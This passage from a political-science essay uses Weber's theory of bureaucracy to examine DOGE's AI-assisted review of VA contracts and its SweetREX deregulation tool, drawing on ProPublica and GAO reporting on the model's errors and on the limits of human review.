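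Several lower courts restricted DOGE in 2025, but higher courts lifted some of the most important orders. A federal judge in Maryland barred its staff from most personal records at the Social Security Administration, but the Supreme Court restored their access in June while the case continued. In July it also let the administration go ahead with planning mass layoffs, without ruling on whether any agency's plan was lawful. Another Maryland judge had found in March that Musk and DOGE probably violated the Constitution when they dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later.

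### Which contracts were "munchable"?

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day.

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE's work at the VA on 17 March and wrote a program for the review the next day, with AI helping to write the code. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the code and a list of the contracts it had flagged. The program worked as follows:

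1. It gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted details such as the contract number and total value.
3. In a second pass over the same opening pages, the model decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. It was supposed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. Grounds for cancelling included work that VA staff could do themselves, diversity programmes and various "soft services".
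4. Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top. He said that no contract ended without human review.

The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

ProPublica also published an analysis of the instructions and some of the model's justifications.

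| Contract | Model's justification | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Internet service for VA offices | Far removed from patient care, and VA staff could probably provide it | The VA cannot work without internet access |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts | No sign of essential medical work, so assumed to be a support service | Staff use the lifts to move patients safely |
| Checks on medical records and billing | A "soft service", although essential for accurate records | The model flagged work it had itself described as essential |

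For the ceiling lifts, the model entered "not found" for every detail of the contract, then treated the missing information as a reason to cancel. The instructions made this kind of error more likely, because the only corrections Lavingia had added after earlier runs dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought a colleague had probably complained that a previous version was not aggressive enough.

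The model also flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly take over the work. But the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that some of the contracted work might be better left to contractors.

The harm the program did is difficult to measure. By June 2025 ProPublica had found that at least two dozen contracts on the list had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine for cancer research. The VA might have cancelled some of them anyway. It said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, and members of Congress complained that the VA's own lists were incomplete and inaccurate, as ProPublica reported.

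Formally, the review had several features of Weber's bureaucracy. Lavingia applied the same written criteria to every contract, the model produced a justification for each decision, and he published a version of the code. Some contractors read it to find out how to keep their contracts. None of the criteria ProPublica analysed concerned a contractor's loyalty to the president.

The review lacked the expert knowledge that Weber thought made bureaucracy superior. Lavingia had been in the job for a day, and the model was given only the opening pages of each contract. Many VA employees said they could not find out who had made the final decision to cancel a contract. In a round of cuts before Lavingia arrived, staff had to justify keeping a contract in no more than 255 characters, or about 40 words.

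Better software would correct some of these faults. Lavingia used an old model because the VA already had a contract for it, and other models at the time could process more than 50 times as much text. But even if a model read every page, someone would still have to decide what counts as "direct patient care" and whether a hospital should lose everything else.

### A program for repealing regulations

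DOGE planned to run about 200,000 federal rules through an AI tool and repeal half of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to Thubron (2025) in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The projected savings were $1.5 trillion.

Staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development saw a presentation of the tool, called SweetREX after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, in the summer of 2025. FedScoop, a publication about government technology, reports that the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review these recommendations and agency staff would make the final decision.

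The guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describes a spreadsheet with one section of the regulations in each row. Reviewers could change only the yellow cells, because the system ignored edits anywhere else. If they wanted a change that the examples did not cover, they were to explain it "as you would to a co-worker", and the language model would include it in the draft. According to the guide, the tool focused on deletions.

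The people who built SweetREX also decided which rules it should look for. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) lists the targets as rules that impose costs on private businesses, limit innovation or classify people by race. None of these criteria concerns what a tenant gains from a housing rule. Officials also planned to have the software write new federal statutes.

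Under legal-rational authority, a government may repeal rules by the proper procedure. American agencies generally have to give reasons for a repeal, and a court can strike it down if the reasons are inadequate. But DOGE had decided to eliminate half the rules before anyone had examined them individually. If a language model then writes the justification for each repeal, the stated reason may have little to do with why the rule was repealed.

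The human review was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Thubron reports that the tool had already misread some laws. If it made a serious mistake in only 1 per cent of 200,000 rules, lawyers would have to find 2,000 mistakes while the administration was reducing staff.

### What remained in late 2026

DOGE had lost its central leadership by November 2025. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said that its principles remained "alive and well" and that agencies would "institutionalize" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain 'alive and well'*. Agencies now had to submit annual staffing plans. DOGE's core temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, as Trump had ordered at the start. GAO notes that the renamed DOGE Service has no end date, so it could continue some of the work.

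The White House said that Trump had a "clear mandate" to eliminate waste and had made significant progress (Fox Business, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). But the administration planned no final report on savings or job cuts (WTOP News, *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts*, 2026). Scholars interviewed by POLITICO for an E&E News article said that DOGE had saved nowhere near the $2 trillion once promised, and that the government had quickly lost expertise.

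Some of DOGE's people and methods moved into the ordinary administration. Clark Minor, a former DOGE operative, became chief information officer and acting chief AI officer at the health department, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Transportation Department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, according to ProPublica. This fits the pattern Weber called routinisation, in which a movement that began around an exceptional leader survives by acquiring offices and procedures.

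Agencies have also begun to replace some of the staff they lost. The National Endowment for the Humanities, which had lost two-thirds of its employees, invited a former employee of the year to an interview in March 2026 (NOTUS's *DOGE Is Officially Ending. Agencies Are Hiring Again*). This gives some support to Weber's view that a government cannot easily do without trained officials.

The recovery is uneven, however. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) finds that in the first eight months of 2026, people left at about the usual rate, while hiring was about a quarter below normal. The VA had hired six claims examiners, the staff who decide whether veterans qualify for disability benefits, when it usually hires about a thousand in the same period. Roughly 2,600 examiners had left since January 2025.

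A government can cut officials without becoming less bureaucratic. In March 2025 a senior VA official wrote to DOGE that AI, other automation and changes in working methods could raise the share of claims decided within 30 days from 3 per cent to 30 per cent or more. If software took over the routine claims, the VA would become more like the Dutch grants agency, which had few caseworkers but applied its rules more strictly than before. A smaller civil service is therefore compatible with the continuity argument. The argument is harder to sustain if the remaining staff and software follow one person's wishes instead of general rules.

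### Patrimonial rule or democratic control?

Before DOGE existed, the political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein applied Weber's idea of patrimonial rule to present-day politics in *The Assault on the State* (2024). They argue that leaders such as Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Trump treat the state as a family business and attack the professional administration that stands in their way. The journalist Jonathan Rauch applied this argument to Trump's second term in The Atlantic in February 2025. He described patrimonialism as a style of governing that can exist in a democracy, because its opposite is bureaucratic procedure, not elections. He thought its main weaknesses were incompetence and corruption.

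Musk's position fits this reading well. A White House official told a court in February 2025 that Musk was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make government decisions, but people inside and outside the government treated him as the head of DOGE. Lavingia asked Musk at a meeting whether he could publish code he had written for the VA, and Musk said yes. In Weber's bureaucracy, this permission would have to come from someone whose office gave him power over the matter.

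Weber also wanted officials to keep public business separate from their private business. Some DOGE staff were special government employees, who work for the government for up to 130 days a year and often have business interests elsewhere. Nine agencies gave GAO records for 64 DOGE staff, and 38 of them had filed financial disclosures with those agencies. Some of the other 26 were supposed to file with another agency, so the missing disclosures do not prove a conflict of interest. GAO could not check further because the Executive Office and ten other agencies did not provide the records it needed.

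Defenders of DOGE first point to Trump's election. Musk told reporters in the Oval Office in February 2025 that the bureaucracy had become an unelected fourth branch of government, and that voters have little say if officials can ignore the president they chose. Trump's deregulation order also gave defenders a legal argument, since it directed agencies to look for rules that Congress had not clearly authorised. An agency that makes rules without legal authority has itself departed from Weber's model.

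Weber shared part of this concern. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. In 1918 Weber blamed much of Germany's political failure on officials in positions that needed politicians.

Weber's chapter on bureaucracy even contains a model for a leader like Trump that is not patrimonial. Under "caesarism", a leader with mass support chooses his own officials and is not bound by tradition. Weber thought that American mayors had reformed their cities in this way, by appointing officials who answered to them. But he described these officials as "highly qualified", a standard that Lavingia's two days of preparation are unlikely to have met.

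Weber's remedy for uncontrolled officials also differed from DOGE's. He wanted parliament to have the power to investigate the administration, and he complained that bureaucrats fought this because they preferred an ill-informed parliament. He later supported a directly elected president too, but as an addition to parliament. DOGE strengthened the president's control over officials while withholding information from Congress's auditors. In *Everything We Know About DOGE (And Why We Don't Know More)*, the group American Oversight also accuses DOGE of dodging transparency laws.

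Valuing bureaucracy as a defence against Trump also raises problems. *The Bureaucratic Vocation* (du Gay, 2020) describes how commentators who had complained about slow, unresponsive officials began to praise them for the same qualities after Trump won the 2016 election. It quotes Zacka's warning that anyone who wants independent officials must accept them even when a government they like is in power. Weber's ethic, under which officials object to an order and then obey it, gives a president's opponents no general right to obstruct him.

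The defenders are right that an elected president may set new aims for the administration and that officials should generally follow them, but that does not justify Musk's informal power or the refusal to answer auditors. The patrimonial reading explains how DOGE gave orders better than it explains the criteria in its software, which were crude and political but did not reward friends. It also does not fully explain the episode, because Trump acted through published orders that people could challenge in court, and his supporters won some of these cases on legal grounds.

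### The Shah's telegraph

Telegraph officials in Persia helped the Shah get around his own administration by reporting to him directly, bypassing local authorities. In the chapter *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints, Weber adds that everyone received the right to complain to the Shah directly by telegraph. A governor could no longer be sure that he controlled what the Shah knew about his province.

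Weber wrote about centralisation, but the Shah was a traditional ruler, not the head of a modern legal state. The telegraph centralised his administration further and increased his personal power. Information technology can therefore extend bureaucracy without making the ruler any more subject to law.

The DOGE teams resembled the telegraph officials in some ways. They sat inside the agencies but worked with a unit close to the president, and they helped agencies build central systems to record every payment on a contract or grant. Databases can give a ruler more power than the telegraph did. The Shah could learn by telegraph that a governor was wasting money, but he still needed someone in the province to stop the waste. A president whose staff control a payment system may be able to stop the payments himself.

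Language models can also make a ruler less dependent on officials who know the files. To reduce this dependence, rulers once set up councils of experts who could check one another. A language model gives a president's staff a cheaper second opinion, and it can read tens of thousands of contracts within the president's 30-day deadline.

The model's second opinion was of little use at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Lavingia was in the position of Weber's amateur facing the experts. He knew almost nothing about hospitals, and the model could not make up for it, so it only helped him make mistakes faster. He still depended on VA staff to correct the contract values. Models have improved greatly since then, and a president who used one today would probably depend less on his officials' goodwill.

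The same technology can also help people who hold a ruler to account. GAO used federal databases to test DOGE's claims about savings, and experts could criticise Lavingia's program because they had his code. A congressional committee could also use a language model to read the VA's contracts, but it would first have to get them. The VA did not give members of Congress even an accurate list of the contracts it had cancelled.

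### Whom does the software serve?

The evidence from DOGE suggests that AI does not inherently serve legal-rational authority. The VA's program applied written criteria to every contract, but nothing in the software required that those criteria come from a statute, that a trained official approve them, or that the person who gave the order have the authority to do so. Weber's point that a bureaucratic apparatus works for whoever controls it is even more true of a program, since this one would have run the same way for a court, a minister or a friend of the president.

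Weber's apparatus, however, consisted of people, who can resist. Frederick's officials ignored his decrees, and the employee at the labour board told Congress what he believed DOGE had done to its systems. Schmitz and Bryson warn about agencies with too few people to resist a government, and that danger is greater when software also reads the files and drafts the rules.

This does not make AI inherently patrimonial either. A legislature can require an agency to publish its criteria, name the official who makes each decision and give auditors access to the records. Austrian courts considered similar questions when they examined the jobseeker model. The United States also had such rules, but they depend on people willing and able to enforce them. DOGE showed how much a president's staff can do before auditors and courts act. GAO published its findings on DOGE's savings and staff in August 2026,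 a month after the temporary organisation closed.
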